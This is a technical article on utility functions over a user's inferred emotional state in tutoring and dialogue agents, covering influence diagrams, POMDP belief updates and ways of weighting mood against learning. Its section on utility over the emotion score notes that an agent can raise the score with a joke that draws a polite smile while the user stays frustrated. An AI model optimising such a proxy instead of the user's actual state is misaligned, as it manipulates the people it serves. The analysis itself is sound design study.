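# Utility functions over a user's inferred emotional state in decision-theoretic agents

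## Decisions that depend on a hidden emotion

A user's emotional state, which many papers call the "affective state", is how the user feels at a given time. A utility function over emotional states scores the possible results of a computer agent's actions partly by which state the user is in. The agent can't observe this state directly, so it computes the probability of each one from signs such as a face on a webcam, a heart rate, the wording of a message or a long pause at the keyboard. It then takes the action with the highest average score, given those probabilities. Researchers designed agents of this kind for educational games in the early 2000s, and by 2026 much the same methods were used to adjust the output of language models during generation.

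A student using a program that teaches arithmetic has got the same problem wrong twice and has now stopped typing. She may be thinking, or she may be frustrated and close to giving up. The program can offer a hint or wait. If she is frustrated, waiting leaves her stuck, but if she is calm, a hint interrupts work that was going well.

How a tutor gives help seems to affect how students feel. In the trial of three AI tutors in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026), learners reported the least frustration with the tutor that answered on request. Frustration was 0.42 higher with a tutor that adjusted its help to what the learner did, and another 0.29 higher with one that held back structure. The difference between those last two is uncertain, however, because when learners were asked to name the most frustrating tutor, 40 chose one and 40 chose the other.

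### Utility and expected utility

Decision theory starts by attaching a number, the utility, to each way things can turn out, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Let the student be either calm or frustrated, and let the tutor's utilities be these:

| | Student calm | Student frustrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | −10 |
| **Hint** | −4 | −2 |

The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern is plausible. Waiting while the student works calmly is the baseline, and ignoring a frustrated student is the worst case. Giving that student a hint recovers most of the lost utility.

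*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) gives some evidence for a penalty on needless hints, though −4 may look harsh. The paper describes work at Microsoft in the 1990s on software that guesses what help its users need. In one study, human experts watched spreadsheet users' screens from another room and typed advice. Although the users had been told that the help system was experimental, they took even poor advice seriously, got distracted and began trying out the features it mentioned. The experts then mistook this for a sign that they had guessed right, and gave more of the same advice.

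The tutor cannot look up which column of the table applies. It has only a probability for each, and the expected utility of an action is the average of that action's utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid E)\, U(a, s)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $s$ is the emotional state, and $E$ is the evidence so far. A decision-theoretic agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

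*Probabilistic Assessment of User's Emotions in Educational Games* (Conati, 2002) uses a slightly different formula for its tutoring agents. It assigns utility to the state $S'$ that follows the action, and the probability of that state, $P(S' \mid E, a)$, depends on the action. The table above uses the emotion the student already has when the tutor acts, so the probability doesn't depend on the action. An agent can therefore raise its utility by changing how the student feels under Conati's formula, but not under the table's.

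### The problem as a diagram

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision under uncertainty, accompanied by tables of numbers. *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, 2011) traces the method to 1973, when analysts at Stanford Research Institute modelled political conflicts in the Persian Gulf for the Defense Intelligence Agency. The founding account, Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagrams* (reprinted in 2005), presents the diagram as something that a computer can process and a person without technical training can read.

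In the graph, rectangles stand for decisions, ovals for chance variables and diamonds for utilities. The tutor's diagram has one rectangle (hint or wait), one diamond (the table of utilities) and two ovals. One oval represents the student's frustration, and the other represents the output of a detector, such as a webcam with software that signals when a face looks frustrated.

What an arrow means depends on where it ends:

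- An arrow into an oval marks a probabilistic dependence. One runs from frustration to the detector, because frustration makes the detector more likely to fire.
- Arrows into the diamond show what the utility is a function of, here the frustration and the decision.
- An arrow into the rectangle shows what information is available at the moment of choice, and the only one comes from the detector.

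No arrow runs from frustration to the decision. That gap is what makes the emotion hidden.

Each oval has a probability table. The table for frustration contains a single prior probability, the 0.3 chance that the student is frustrated before the detector gives any reading. The detector's table is an observation model, which gives the probability of each sign given each emotional state. The detector fires for 80% of frustrated students and 20% of calm ones. The tutor needs the probability of each emotional state given the sign, which it calculates using Bayes' rule.

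Together with the four utilities, that makes seven numbers, which are enough to work out what the tutor should do when the detector fires and when it doesn't (the calculation comes later). Bielza and colleagues illustrate the method with an oil driller who can order a seismic test before drilling. The driller's problem has nearly the same structure, with oil in place of frustration, but the driller also decides whether to run the test.

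### Repeated decisions

A tutor makes this choice repeatedly, and a student's frustration carries over from one moment to the next. A dynamic decision network repeats the influence diagram for each time step, or slice, and adds arrows from one slice to the next. In Conati's network, these arrows make a student more likely to feel an emotion if she felt it a moment ago, and the emotion slowly decays unless a new event revives it. Conati and Zhou, in *A Probabilistic Framework For Recognizing and Affecting Emotions*, add a slice whenever the student or the agent acts, and they assume that two slices are enough to capture the dependencies that matter. The agent in Conati's paper looks one step ahead, comparing its actions by their expected utility in the next slice.

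To plan further ahead, an agent can use a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In *Affect Control Processes*, Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali (2013) define a POMDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and the action, a set of observations with an observation model, and a reward for each step. The aim is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on the probabilities of the states, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A hint that irritates the student now could then still be the right choice if it spares her a worse half-hour. Hoey and colleagues draw the POMDP as a dynamic decision network. In their tutoring example, the hidden state covers what the student knows and how her recent tests went, and they mention her level of frustration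 as a possible addition.

*Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) applies this plan to a language model that changes its style in the middle of an answer according to the reader's face. Its POMDP has four hidden states: Engaged, Confused, Frustrated and Bored. The model can carry on unchanged or switch to one of five styles, such as simpler wording or a concrete example. The reward is positive for Engaged and negative for the other three states, with a small penalty to discourage excessive intervention, like the needless-hint penalty in the tutor's table. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward one step later counts for 95% as much.

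Recordings of real people over long sessions are scarce, so Schuchert and Holz estimated the transition and observation probabilities from 24,929 synthetic sessions generated with GPT-4o. They tested the system on 20 people. Interactions took 73 seconds on average, compared with 100 for the unmodified Llama-3 model. Self-reported frustration, one of the states the reward penalises, was slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study compared the whole system with ordinary chatbots, so it is hard to say how much of the time saved came from the POMDP and how much from the shorter, simpler styles.

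### The belief and its update

The agent's belief is its probability distribution over the hidden state, given all it has observed and done. In one synthetic dialogue from *Aura*, the belief is 0.57 for Confused, 0.23 for Engaged, 0.12 for Frustrated and 0.08 for Bored, and the system responds by clarifying.

Each new step changes the belief in two stages. The first is prediction: the agent takes its last belief and its last action, and uses the transition model to work out where the student is likely to be now. The second is correction, in which the agent multiplies the predicted probability of each state by the probability of the new observation in that state, then rescales so that the results add up to 1. Hoey and colleagues and Schuchert and Holz use essentially the same formula:

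$$b_t(s') = \eta\, O(o_t \mid s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s)$$

The sum is the prediction, $O$ is the observation model and $\eta$ is the rescaling constant.

Suppose the tutor's last belief gave frustration a probability of 0.5, and the tutor then made the problem easier. Suppose also that 60% of frustrated students stay frustrated after such a change, and that 10% of calm students become frustrated (these figures are separate from those in the hint-or-wait example). The predicted probability of frustration is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. Now the student frowns, which 60% of frustrated students and 20% of calm ones do. This gives 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21 for frustration and 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.13 for calm, so the new probability of frustration is 0.21 / 0.34, or about 0.62. The frown raised the probability by more than the easier problem had lowered it. The hint-or-wait example has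 no earlier step, so it uses the prior of 0.3 in place of the prediction and needs only the correction.

Both stages need probabilities, and for prediction, designers often derive them from psychological theory. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning based AI tutor for Socratic Interdisciplinary Instruction* (2025) describes a simulated student whose frustration rises when a question's difficulty exceeds her current mastery by more than a margin, and whose boredom rises when she already knows the material. These rules are sensible, but they describe students in general, and a particular student may well not follow them.

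A language model can help correct the agent's belief. The support agent in *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) treats the user's need, rather than their emotion, as the hidden variable and keeps several written guesses about it. After each user reply, a language model computes how probable the reply's words would be from a person with each need, and the agent turns these scores into a belief. Each score is averaged over the length of the reply, whereas Bayes' rule would use the probability of the whole reply. Unless a later step rescales the scores, a long and revealing message will therefore change the belief less than it should.

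A belief is also different from an emotion score, the number that a classifier or sensor outputs as its reading of the emotion. The two are easy to confuse in *Aura*, where the face-reading software outputs a distribution over the same four states as the belief. Schuchert and Holz treat that output as an observation because they regard faces as noisy proxies for what a person feels. A system that used the score as its belief would discard its earlier inferences and what its designers knew about the classifier's errors.

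### Ways to represent an emotion

So far the emotion has been a variable with a few named values, which is a common choice for tutoring systems. *DASKT* (2025), a method for predicting students' answers, uses frustration, concentration, boredom and confusion, almost the same list as *Aura*. Named categories make the utility easy to write because each one just needs a number. But the values of a single variable exclude one another. A belief split evenly between Confused and Frustrated means that the agent cannot tell which state the student is in, and it cannot represent a student who is both. The simulated student mentioned above avoids this by having a separate level for each feeling.

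The second approach describes emotions along two dimensions: valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and arousal, which is how strongly it stirs the person up. These dimensions fit the sensors better than named emotions do. Conati points out that skin conductance is a very good indicator of arousal but cannot identify valence, so an excited student and a furious one could look alike from skin conductance alone. Heart rate helps a little, because it tends to rise more with negative emotions.

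Hoey and colleagues put a probability distribution over a continuous space with three dimensions (evaluation, potency and activity), so adding emotion words doesn't make the model larger. They also argue that the spread of the distribution can represent mixed emotions. Perhaps it can, but it also has to represent the agent's uncertainty, and it isn't obvious how to tell the two apart.

Appraisal theories explain emotions by their causes. The theory of Ortony, Clore and Collins (OCC) defines 22 emotions, each a positive or negative reaction to events, people or objects, which a person judges against her own goals and preferences. Conati and Zhou use six of them, as three two-valued variables: joy or distress about an event, pride or shame about oneself, and admiration or reproach towards the agent. The positive emotion in each pair becomes more probable as an event satisfies more of the student's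 goals. The goals are hidden too, so the network infers them from personality tests and how the student plays.

Treating the emotion as a hidden variable lets the agent combine evidence about its causes with evidence about its effects. In Conati's example, a student makes a mistake and the agent gives her help she did not ask for. Her high heart rate suggests a negative emotion but doesn't show whether it is shame or reproach. Then she frowns, which is associated with angry emotions, so reproach becomes more probable. That makes it more probable that she wanted to succeed by herself, and the best action may be to leave her alone. Another student might feel reproach because she wanted to avoid mistakes and the agent didn't help, and for her the best action is to help.

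Such a model needs many probabilities that nobody has measured. Conati estimated most of hers from qualitative findings in the literature, and Conati and Zhou set the links between game events and goals by subjective judgement. The hint-or-wait example avoids this problem by including only one kind of frustration, for which a hint is always better than waiting. Its table therefore cannot represent Conati's first student, who frowns at help she never wanted.

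## What exactly the utility is defined over

Two tutoring agents with the same sensors, beliefs and available actions can behave differently because their designers defined utility over different things. The utility can depend on the student's emotion after the action, how well the action suits her current emotion, the detector's numerical output, or how certain the agent is. It can also depend on the task alone, in which case the emotion matters only because it changes how the task goes. These five designs are easy to confuse because each could fairly be described as "an agent that responds to the user's feelings."

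### Utility over the resulting emotion

Conati's formula, which assigns utility to the state after the action, belongs to a network with two time slices. Each slice has an oval for what the student has learned and another for her emotional state, and an arrow runs from each oval to its counterpart in the later slice. The emotional state also has an arrow to her bodily expressions, which in turn have an arrow to the sensors. The agent's action is a rectangle in the later slice. The utility node is in the later slice too, and only two arrows enter it, from learning and from emotional state:

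$$EU(a) = \sum_{\ell', s'} P(\ell', s' \mid E, a)\, U(\ell', s')$$

Here $\ell'$ is what the student knows after the action and $s'$ is how she then feels. No arrow runs from the action or the sensors to the utility. A hint therefore affects the utility only through her learning and mood. Sensor readings taken after the action are new evidence about which emotion it produced, but a smile does not itself add to the utility.

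Conati built the model for Prime Climb, a game in which two players climb a mountain of numbered sections. A player falls if her number shares a factor with her partner's, as 42 and 9 do. Some students kept falling but still ignored the game's tools for factorising numbers, so Conati wanted an agent that would intervene without spoiling the fun. The utility function sets the agent's role. A tutoring-oriented agent assigns high utility to states in which the student has learned a lot, and a game-oriented agent to states in which she is positively engaged. Conati concentrates on assessing emotion and, for simplicity, ignores any relation between emotion and learning. The paper therefore shows clearly where the utility goes in the diagram but offers little evidence about how such an agent would perform.

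The reward in *Aura* belongs to the same design, though this is not obvious from the notation. $R(s,a)$ depends on the present state and action, and the action cannot change the present state. But later rewards also count, so when Schuchert and Holz's system switches to simpler wording, the benefit comes in later steps, when the reader is more likely to be Engaged.

### Utility over fit

Utility can instead be defined over how well the agent's help suits the user's current emotion. Liao, Zhang and colleagues designed an influence diagram of this kind for people in stressful jobs, such as air traffic controllers and emergency dispatchers (*Toward a decision-theoretic framework for affect recognition and user assistance*, 2006). Their system chooses among doing nothing, giving a warning, lightening the workload and stopping the person from working.

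The diagram has three kinds of utility node:

- One has arrows from both the emotional state and the assistance. It holds the benefit of help that suits the state and the penalty for help that doesn't. Reducing a very stressed user's workload gets a high positive value, and making the task harder gets a low negative one.
- One has an arrow from the assistance only and holds the cost of giving it, including the interruption.
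- Each sensor has a node of its own for the cost of running it, which the system uses to decide which sensors to switch on.

In the diagram, the possible causes of the emotional state, such as workload and the importance of the user's goal, are above it, and the evidence from the body, behaviour and task performance is below it. Liao and colleagues give each emotion a separate oval because a person can be stressed and tired at once.

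Once the sensor readings are in, the expected utility of giving assistance $d_t$ is

$$EU(d_t) = \sum_{s_t} P(s_t \mid e_t, d_{t-1})\, g(s_t, d_t) + c(d_t)$$

where $e_t$ is the evidence, $g$ is the benefit or penalty for the pairing, and $c$ is the cost, written as a negative number. The previous assistance $d_{t-1}$ appears in the probability because it may have changed how the user feels now. The assistance under consideration does not. The diagram does have an arrow from today's assistance to tomorrow's emotion, but the agent looks only one step ahead, so that arrow helps it estimate the next emotion and plays no part in the present choice.

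Liao and colleagues describe the benefit of assistance as its potential to return the user to a productive state, but in the formula that potential appears only as a number the designer wrote into $g$. This is a little odd, though it works if the designer was right about what helps.

The hint-or-wait table from the arithmetic tutor is also a utility over fit, but its four numbers can be derived from a utility over the resulting emotion. Suppose that a frustrated student counts −10, a calm one counts 0, and any hint subtracts 1. Suppose also that waiting leaves the student's emotion unchanged, that 10% of frustrated students stay frustrated after a hint, and that a hint frustrates 30% of calm students. A hint to a frustrated student is then worth −1 − 0.1 × 10 = −2, and a hint to a calm one is worth −1 − 0.3 × 10 = −4. Waiting is worth −10 when the student is frustrated and 0 when the student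 is calm. These values match the table, so for a single choice, tutors using the two utilities will always do the same thing.

The two tutors behave differently when the designer's assumptions do not hold. Suppose this student finds hints useless and stays frustrated after 95% of them. A tutor with a utility over the resulting emotion can learn this from experience and update its transition model. It then values a hint at −1 − 9.5 = −10.5, which is worse than waiting. The tutor with the table still values a hint at −2 and will keep giving hints until somebody rewrites the table.

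A POMDP's reward function can also define utility over the fit between the agent's action and the user's emotional state. In *Affective Dialogue Management Using Factored POMDPs*, Bui, Zwiers and colleagues (2010) illustrate the method with a tutoring agent that can comfort the student, encourage her, or check how she feels. The reward is 10 for comforting a student in a negative state and 5 for encouraging one in a positive state. Either action gets −10 in the wrong state, and checking always gets −1. These rewards don't measure the student's mood, since an agent that always knew the right response would receive twice as much reward per step with an unhappy student as with a happy one.

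### Utility over the emotion score

In the third design the arrow into the utility node comes from the detector's next reading:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid E, a)\, u(z')$$

Here $z'$ is the emotion score after the action. The score may be a label, a probability or a number on a scale. The POMDP formalism permits a reward that depends on $z'$. Bui and colleagues note that a reward can depend on the observation as well as on the state and the action without changing the framework's fundamental properties.

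The agent in *Aura* has a different design and uses the same score only as evidence. An agent can therefore use a classifier without its utility being defined over the classifier's output. That depends on whether the score enters the utility node or only the belief.

With a fixed detector, the difference can look small. Suppose the arithmetic tutor receives −10 when its detector fires and 0 when it doesn't. If the detector fires 80% of the time for a frustrated student and 20% for a calm one, their average utilities are −8 and −2. The tutor still ranks calm above frustrated, but the detector's noise has shrunk the gap from 10 to 6, so the student's feelings matter less relative to the same 1-point penalty for giving a hint.

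The ranking holds only if the reading depends only on the emotion. A joke that gets a polite smile improves the reading, so it succeeds under a utility defined over the reading, even though the student may be as frustrated as before.

Most recent published cases come from training language models against simulated users. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025), a user simulator responds to each of the model's replies with the user's next message and an emotion label. Positive labels score +1, neutral labels 0 and negative labels −1. The training compares several replies to the same conversation and rewards those that score better than the others, so a neutral reaction from a furious customer could be a very good result.

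In *EIBench* (2026), the simulator keeps two numbers for the user, one for the intensity of negative emotion and one for the relationship with the model, and updates both after every reply. Their final values determine a reward between −1 and 1. In training only, each turn that makes the user less upset or more willing to engage receives a second reward. *EmoLLM* (2026) includes a reward for the whole conversation, equal to the predicted emotional-state score at the end minus the score at the beginning.

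These papers also differ over whether to score the level of the emotion or the change in it. *MICA* (2026) represents the user's state as a point and tries to bring it closer to the origin. It rewards the reduction in distance from one turn to the next, because rewarding closeness after each reply would give too much credit for a poor reply to a user who was already doing well, and too little for a good reply to one in a bad state.

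Whether the reward is the change in distance or the distance itself affects the total reward for a conversation. Suppose two conversations start at distance 8. In the first, the distance drops to 2 after one reply and stays there. In the second, it stays at 8 after one reply and drops to 2 after the next. The reductions add up to 6 in both, but if the reward is minus the distance after each reply, the totals are −4 and −10. Without discounting, adding up the changes ignores how long the user spent upset, which adding up the levels takes into account.

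A simulated user may have no emotion beyond the score that represents it. In *EIBench*, the user's feelings consist entirely of the simulator's state, so a utility over the score and a utility over the resulting emotion are the same during training. They differ when the model talks to a person.

### Utility over the belief

An agent's utility can also depend on its own belief, for example on how certain it is of what the student feels. Ordinary POMDPs don't allow this, since their rewards depend on the state and the action. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López et al., 2010) proposes the ρPOMDP, in which the reward is a function $\rho(b, a)$ of the belief and the action. In the diagram, the arrow into the utility node would come from the agent's whole probability distribution rather than from the oval for the emotion.

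Not every function of the belief gives a new design. Consider this one:

$$\rho(b, a) = \sum_s b(s)\, r(s, a)$$

A utility over the agent's belief about the user's emotion can be linear in that belief. It is then the expected value of an ordinary reward $r$, which any agent with a utility over emotions already computes. Araya-López and colleagues derive the belief reward of an ordinary POMDP this way. If $r$ gives −10 for frustration and 0 otherwise, a 50% belief in frustration is worth −5, and the agent gets no reward for certainty itself.

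For example, the tutor might think there is an even chance that the student is frustrated, and a quick check will move that probability to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance. The expected utility is −5 before the check and either −9 or −1 after it, which still averages −5. The check doesn't change how the student feels, and on average it gains nothing. Under Bayes' rule, the beliefs that a check might produce always average out to the belief before it, so the expected value of any linear function of the belief also stays the same.

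A curved function behaves differently. Araya-López and colleagues use negative entropy, adjusted so that it starts from zero:

$$\rho(b) = \log_2 |S| + \sum_s b(s) \log_2 b(s)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of possible states. With two states it is 0 when the belief is evenly split and 1 when the agent is certain. At 0.9 or 0.1 it is about 0.53. The same check is therefore worth 0.53 to the tutor, even if the tutor has nothing to offer the student and will never use the result. That is what it means to value information for its own sake. The function also gives the same reward for certainty that the student is miserable as for certainty that she is happy.

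Agents with ordinary rewards gather information because they can use it to choose better actions. Suppose the agent that can comfort, encourage or check has an even belief about the student's state and two moves left. In the model of Bui and colleagues, a check reads her state correctly 90% of the time, and her state may change between moves. If the agent comforts first, its expected total is −1, with 0 for the first move and at best −1 for the second. If it checks first, it gets −1 for the check, then comforts or encourages according to the result, for an expected total of 4.75. If it could not choose between comforting and encouraging, it would have much less reason to check.

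Araya-López and colleagues raise the objection that information may always be a means to an end, in which case a well-defined problem should need only ordinary rewards. They answer that designers sometimes separate finding something out from acting on it, as in surveillance or exploring an unknown area. A monitor that reports a student's emotions to a human teacher is a plausible case, since its designer may not know what the teacher will do with the report. The objection has merit for a tutor that chooses its own response, because a separate bonus for certainty would reward checks that don't help the student.

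$\rho$ can also combine an expected reward over states with a measure of uncertainty. Araya-López and colleagues prove that if this measure is convex, meaning that it curves upward towards certainty, then the value of a belief, counting future rewards, is convex too. Existing POMDP algorithms then work with limited changes. Many of these algorithms need functions made of flat pieces, and representing negative entropy exactly would take infinitely many. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions For Scaling Up Active Perception* (2020) describes how to approximate it with a set of straight lines that each touch the curve.

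A designer can also reverse the sign and reward uncertainty. Molloy (2026), in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions*, mentions privacy-preserving control as a use for this. For example, an employer might not want an office assistant to infer the staff's moods. Such rewards are usually not convex, so the older theorem doesn't cover them. Molloy bounds how sharply the value can change as the belief changes. Over an unlimited horizon, previous bounds of this kind worked only for discount factors below 0.5, which excludes the 0.95 used in *Aura*. Molloy's bounds hold for every discount factor below 1.

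### Utility over the task alone

The last design has no utility over emotion. *Toward Affective Dialogue Modeling using Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by Bui, Zwiers and colleagues, describes a rescue worker in an unsafe tunnel who needs a route to get injured people out. The worker is at one of three locations, and the system must learn which before it can give directions. It can ask for the location, confirm one, give a route, or give up. The worker may be under stress, which the system can't observe directly.

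The version from 2010, in which giving up means passing the worker to a human operator, has these rewards:

| What the system does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gives the route for the correct location | 10 |
| Gives the route for a wrong location | −10 |
| Passes the worker to a human operator | −3 |
| Asks for a location the worker has already stated, or confirms one before the worker has stated any | −2 |
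| Asks or confirms at any other time | −1 |

The earlier version gives −5 for giving up. Neither has an entry for stress. In symbols, the reward is $R(g, d, a)$, where $g$ is the location, $d$ is whether the worker has stated it, and $a$ is the system's action. Stress, $s$, appears in a different place, the probability of the worker's reply:

$$P(\text{reply} \mid a, g, s)$$

The diagram has an arrow from stress to the reply but none from stress to the utility node, so a terrified worker who answers every question correctly doesn't lower the system's utility.

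In this model, a calm worker never makes a mistake, but a stressed worker answers a request for the location incorrectly with probability $p_e$ and a request for confirmation incorrectly with probability $p_e / 1.5$. The second probability is lower on the assumption that answering yes or no is easier than naming a place. If $p_e$ is 0.3, the error rates are 30% and 20%. A sign of stress is therefore a reason to confirm the location before sending anyone down a tunnel.

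The rewards determine how much stress lowers the expected total. With a calm worker and perfect hearing, the system asks once and gives the route, for a total of −1 + 10 = 9. The model spreads wrong replies evenly over the two other locations and a stray yes or no. If the worker is stressed throughout, with $p_e$ at 0.3, and the system asks again after a stray yes or no but otherwise trusts the answer, the expected total drops to about 5.3.

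Bui and colleagues compared a policy that took account of stress with one that ignored it. In their simulations, $p_e$ rose from 0, where stress has no effect on the worker's replies, to 0.8, where a stressed worker replies almost at random. The average return of both policies fell as $p_e$ rose. The two were equal at 0, and the policy that took account of stress did better from 0.1 upward. It also beat three hand-written strategies, the best of which asked for confirmation only when the worker seemed stressed. In the earlier paper, they had also varied the noise in the system's observations, and found that the expected return still depended on $p_e$ when the observations were perfect.

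These results deserve some caution because the simulated worker had the same structure and assumptions about stress as the model behind the policy, so the policy was based on a correct model of the user from the start. Bui and colleagues say that a reliable model of stress is very hard to get in practice, and they suggest a comparison with real users. Their general model also allows the system's mistakes to raise the worker's stress, but they set that effect to zero in these experiments, so stress changed by chance and the system could only adapt to it.

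*τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) has a similar structure for language-model agents that use software tools on a user's behalf. The simulated user's emotion affects what the user writes but not the task or its objective. A dissatisfied user can also quit, which brings a reward of −1 if the task is incomplete. Anger can therefore affect the agent's reward only if it leads the user to quit or to give confusing instructions.

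### A user who smiles while upset

*Acted vs. natural frustration and delight* reports an experiment in which people smiled when they were frustrated. In 90% of cases, participants did not smile when acting out frustration, but in 90% of cases they did smile when a task caused them significant frustration, by their own report. The task, according to Live Science's *Frustrated?*, was a long online form that deleted everything when they pressed "submit". In still images, these smiles looked much like smiles of delight at a video of a baby. They were easier to tell apart on video, because the happy smiles often built up gradually, while the frustrated ones appeared and faded quickly.

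Suppose an assistant is watching through a webcam as the form disappears and the user smiles. It can do nothing, or it can apologise and bring back a saved draft.

An agent whose utility is defined over the resulting emotion succeeds if the user is less frustrated a minute later, regardless of her expression. If the utility is defined over fit, the agent succeeds by giving help that suits a frustrated person, so restoring the draft counts as a success at that moment even if she stays annoyed for the rest of the afternoon. Either agent might misread her smile and do nothing, but that would be a failure by its own utility.

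If the utility is defined over the emotion score, the assistant has already succeeded, provided that its classifier labels the smile as delight. Restoring the draft could even lower the score if she stops smiling to concentrate on the form.

The agent that values certainty can earn more reward from a smile when it is less well informed. Suppose half of the users at this point are frustrated and half are delighted, and 90% of the delighted ones smile. If the agent learned about frustration from acted faces, it expects only 10% of frustrated users to smile, so her smile lowers its probability of frustration from 50% to 10%. The entropy reward for that confident mistake is about 0.53. If the agent learned from natural frustration, it expects 90% of frustrated users to smile, so the probability stays at 50% and the reward is 0. The better-informed agent does, however, have more to gain from watching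 how quickly the smile fades.

If an agent's utility is defined over the task alone, success means that the user submits the form. The agent has a good reason to restore her lost draft, since that saves her from retyping everything, and it would have the same reason if she were delighted. Her frustration matters to the agent only if frustrated people make more typing errors or give up on forms.

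## Weighing the user's emotion against other goals

Conati's tutoring-oriented and game-oriented agents differ in how much weight their utility functions give to learning and mood. Expected utility ranks actions by a single number, so the designer of either agent has to decide how much learning a better mood is worth.

Multi-attribute utility theory is the part of decision theory that deals with such combinations. The simplest one is a weighted sum:

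$$U = wL + (1-w)E$$

Here $L$ is how much the student has learned, $E$ is her mood, and $w$ is the weight. All three range from 0 to 1. At $w = 1$ only learning counts, and at $w = 0$ only mood does.

### When a weighted sum is legitimate

In the formula, an extra 0.1 of learning is worth $0.1w$ whether the student is cheerful or miserable. The formula is legitimate only if the designer agrees that the value of more learning doesn't depend on mood.

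Here is a quick way to check. Suppose one lesson has an even chance of going perfectly ($L = 1$, $E = 1$) and an even chance of going completely wrong (both 0). In another lesson the student either learns everything and hates it, or has a lovely time and learns nothing, again with even chances. Average learning and average mood are 0.5 in both lessons, so both have an expected utility of 0.5 whatever the weight. A teacher might well prefer the second lesson, since it guarantees the student something, but no value of $w$ can express that preference. It takes an extra term:

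$$U = w_L L + w_E E + kLE$$

If $k$ is negative, learning adds less utility when the student is happy, and the second lesson has the higher utility. A positive $k$ would suit a designer who thinks that learning fractions has little value if the student is miserable.

This condition concerns values, though it is easily mistaken for a claim about causes. Frustrated students may learn less, but that effect belongs in the probabilistic model, as an arrow from emotional state to learning. The weighted sum can still be the right utility function, and a designer who added $kLE$ to it to cover the same effect would count that effect twice.

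### A drill or a game

Suppose the arithmetic tutor can set a drill, with expected learning of 0.8 and expected mood of 0.3, or a game, with 0.4 and 0.8. Then

$$EU(\text{drill}) = 0.8w + 0.3(1-w) = 0.3 + 0.5w$$

$$EU(\text{game}) = 0.4w + 0.8(1-w) = 0.8 - 0.4w$$

The two are equal when $0.9w = 0.5$, or $w = 5/9 \approx 0.56$. The tutor sets the drill if the weight is higher than this and the game if it is lower. At $w = 5/9$, the drill's gain of 0.4 in learning exactly offsets its loss of 0.5 in mood, so one unit of learning counts as much as 1.25 units of mood.

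A weight has meaning only relative to the scales of the quantities it combines. Suppose the designer notices that students' moods in this program always stay between 0.3 and 0.8, and stretches the scale so that 0.3 becomes 0 and 0.8 becomes 1. The students feel the same as before, but the drill now has a mood of 0 and the game a mood of 1. The expected utilities become $0.8w$ and $1 - 0.6w$, so the tutor now switches from the game to the drill at $w = 5/7$, or about 0.71. A tutor with a weight of 0.6 therefore sets the drill on the old scale and the game on the new one.

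To keep the tutor's behaviour the same, the designer would have to raise the weight on learning from 0.6 to 0.75. The stretch doubled every difference in mood, so the ratio of the learning weight to the mood weight has to double as well, from 1.5 to 3. Because the weights depend on the scale, it is more useful to ask a teacher how much learning they would give up to move a student from the bottom of the mood scale to the top than to ask whether learning is "more important" than mood. The teacher has to know what the two ends of the scale stand for.

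### A minimum acceptable mood

A designer who can't decide how much learning a given improvement in mood is worth might set a minimum mood instead, such as 0.5. The tutor then chooses the activity that teaches the most while keeping mood at or above that minimum. Rescaling mood doesn't change the choice as long as the designer rescales the minimum too.

With the floor at 0.5, the tutor rejects the drill and sets the game. It would do so even if the drill taught ten times as much, and it would also reject a drill with a mood of 0.49. Above the floor, mood has no effect on the choice. A weighted sum has no such cutoff, but it will accept any drop in mood if the gain in learning is large enough to offset it. If both are scored from 0 to 1, the possible gain in learning is limited, and so is the drop in mood it can offset.

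The two rules can also disagree whatever the weight. If the options include a quiz with learning of 0.55 and mood of 0.5, the floor rule ranks it above the game, because the quiz teaches more and its mood just meets the floor. A weighted sum never ranks the quiz first. At $w = 5/9$ the quiz scores 0.53, while the drill and the game both score 0.58. The drill beats the quiz at higher weights, and the game beats it at lower ones.

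A tutor that set the drill 60% of the time and the game 40% of the time would average 0.64 for learning and 0.5 for mood. That is better than the quiz on learning and equal on mood, although the quiz may look like a sensible compromise that the weighted sum does not select. However, mood is at 0.3 during every drill. Whether the quiz is a good idea therefore depends on whether the floor applies to each activity or to the average, and a designer who sets a floor needs to specify which.

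### Final mood, average mood and change in mood

The examples so far give the student a single mood value for each activity. Over a lesson her mood goes up and down, so the designer has to choose what the utility function counts. Suppose her mood starts at 0.6 and the tutor can set either a hard puzzle, which she eventually solves, or an easy game.

| | Mood after each third of the lesson | Final | Average | Change from start |
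|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard puzzle** | 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| **Easy game** | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | +0.1 |

The final mood favours the puzzle and the average favours the game. Learning doesn't raise this problem to the same degree, since what matters is mostly what the student knows at the end. A bad half-hour is still a bad half-hour even if it ends well, so the average seems the more natural measure if the designer values mood for its own sake. If good mood matters because it brings the student back tomorrow, the final mood might be the better choice. (Whether a pleasant feeling is good for her at all is a separate question.)

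The change in mood also favours the puzzle. As with the reductions in distance in *MICA*, the changes add up to the final mood minus the starting mood, and the tutor can't alter the starting mood. For one student and one lesson, the change in mood and the final mood therefore always rank the tutor's options the same way. They can rank two tutors with different students differently, because a tutor whose students arrive miserable has more room to improve their mood.

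Discounting alters this. With a discount factor of $\gamma$ and a mood of $m_t$ at step $t$, the total over an unlimited horizon is

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t (m_{t+1} - m_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t m_{t+1} - m_0$$

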